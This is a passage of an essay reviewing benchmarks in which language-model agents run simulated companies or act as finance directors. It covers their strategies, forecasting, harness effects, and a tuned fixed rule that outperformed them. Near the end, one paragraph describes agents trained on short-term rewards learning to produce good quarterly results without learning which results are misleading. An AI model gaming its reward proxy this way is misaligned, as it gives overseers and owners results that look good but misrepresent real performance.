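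The best runs followed different strategies. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end and was still revising its plan in the last weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early, then became passive and had no customers by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest but let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. Two of the three profitable runs ended with cash but no customers. A real owner would probably count that as a failure, because a company with no customers is worth little beyond its cash.

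Intermediate results can be a poor guide to how a strategy will turn out. In its best run, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but finished with $33,000.

### How the stronger models used their signals

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better at extracting information from the company's records than the three weaker models Chen and colleagues compared them with. On day 231, for example, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by plan and by how early they had joined. It found that 71% of early customers on one plan had cancelled at renewal, compared with 3% on another, and used these rates to forecast the next week's income.

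Every week, each agent also had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. The two stronger models made much smaller forecast errors in the first weeks. They also spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each customer group, which they could learn only from past sales. This comparison of five models shows that the skills occur together, but not that better forecasting caused the better results.

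The software around the model also affected results. The standard harness deleted the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a file of its own notes, so each weekly plan depended on what the agent had written down. Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' coding tools, took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money than in the standard harness. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the tools' instructions are written for software work.

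When the simulation lasted only 50 days, no model finished above its starting balance. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a near-term goal. But large investments in this simulation pay back late, so 50 days may be too short for most good strategies to make a profit.

### Why a fixed rule won

The rule that beat every model made no calls to a language model. It fixed prices, usage limits and the product's quality tier, concentrated advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusted only server capacity, based on recent use. This is close to an open-loop plan, and the rule ended with more money than agents that could reconsider everything each week.

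Chen and colleagues chose this rule by searching over many settings and keeping the best. The search used the results of complete runs, while each agent had one attempt and no knowledge of how earlier attempts had gone. The rule's advantage may therefore come from experience that no real company can have, since nobody can run the same 500 days again with different prices. This makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears for Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules do as well as sophisticated ones over long horizons. It is also weaker evidence for the possible explanation that the agents replanned too much.

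The room for improvement is also disputed. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company could earn up to 2.2 billion dollars in this market, about 140 times as much as the rule did. If so, better strategy would greatly increase earnings, contrary to the essay. However, the estimate adds up what every customer group could pay at the best prices, and an agent has to discover those prices while it runs the company. The estimate is therefore probably far more than even an excellent strategist could earn.

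### A finance director who has to pay to look

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower job over a longer period. Its agents manage the finances of a simulated company for 132 months, and the run ends with a score of zero if cash becomes negative. Each month the agent can do only one of three things: close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, try to raise money, or wait. An agent that closes the books therefore cannot try to raise money that month.

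Money arrives one to six months after a successful request, and the company receives 70% to 100% of what it asked for. To be safe, an agent has to ask at least six months before the cash runs out, possibly using outdated figures. Debt is easier to get than new share capital, but interest payments make every later month harder to survive.

Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. Larger models did not reliably do better, and one with 9 billion parameters clearly beat another with 397 billion. Han and colleagues interpret the results as a gap in long-horizon ability. A run also scores zero if cash is negative in any month, which makes the test closer to a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the chance of failure were constant, a 16% survival rate over 132 months would correspond to a failure rate of about 1.4% per month.

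### How much a simulated company can show

These simulations include several things that make real strategy hard, such as hidden preferences, delayed effects and a changing market, but they leave out others. Chen and colleagues represent a product by a single number for quality, because they found no reliable way to judge new product ideas, and they omit fundraising, security and legal compliance. Honda's change from large motorcycles to small ones would be hard to represent in such a simulation.

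The known end date also makes the task less realistic. An agent that will be judged only on its cash on day 500 should stop investing well before then and let its customers leave. A few real projects end on a fixed date, but most companies have no such final day.

The competitor in CEO-Bench follows a formula, so it can't bluff, learn or change its goal. In that respect the simulation is easier than real business, where rivals can falsify feedback or move faster than it arrives. It may be harder in another respect, because the agent has to infer nearly everything from tables and short posts, while a human manager can ask customers what they want, call a former colleague or hire an expert. Chen and colleagues compare their agents with a rule and an estimated ceiling but not with human managers, so we can't conclude from the low scores that people would do better.

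Success on such tests could also overstate real ability. Developers who can restart a simulated company thousands of times can train a model on it, as others did with the beer game. The model could then do very well in that market and still do poorly in one it has never seen. The evidence so far is that agents can carry out each part of a manager's work but run the whole company unreliably, though these tests did not include the newest models.

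### Choosing which signals to trust

Volcker, Honda's managers and the agents in CEO-Bench all had many signals and had to decide which ones to act on. The argument for replanning holds only if choosing signals is a short-horizon skill that an agent can learn from quick feedback. If it is the long-horizon skill, a long task is just as hard with replanning, and the difficulty lies in choosing what to check.

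The best argument for the first answer is that a question about the distant future can be a short task. An analyst who wants to know which first-year figures predict a company's survival can test each candidate in an afternoon against the records of thousands of companies that have already succeeded or failed. Christiano argued in the thread under the essay by Barak and Edelman that most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions. He also noted that language models trained only to predict the next word already learn a good deal about how the world develops over longer periods. A model trained on accounts of many strategies and their outcomes may be able to identify which early signs mattered without having carried out a long strategy itself.

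The case for the second answer is that records only cover strategies that somebody has already tried. A new strategy can break the link between a signal and the outcome, as the heart drugs in CAST did, and the first real test of that link takes as long as the strategy itself. Christiano mentioned the view that almost all long tasks provide rich feedback over short horizons, if one knows what to look for. But the dispute is about that skill, and he left open how much of the work of forming new concepts or deeply understanding a field requires a long horizon.

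Training may also fail to teach long-term planning. According to *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard*, a comment in an online discussion, an agent can usually do well on short-term feedback with something simpler, and training tends to find that simpler solution. An agent rewarded for good quarterly results learns to produce them, but it has no incentive to learn which of them are misleading.

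CEO-Bench offers some evidence for each side. Claude Fable 5 had never seen the simulated market, but it found useful signals in the company's own records. In its best run, it earned about 80% as much as a rule that Chen and colleagues had tuned on complete runs. In another run with the same random seed, the company went bankrupt on about day 385.
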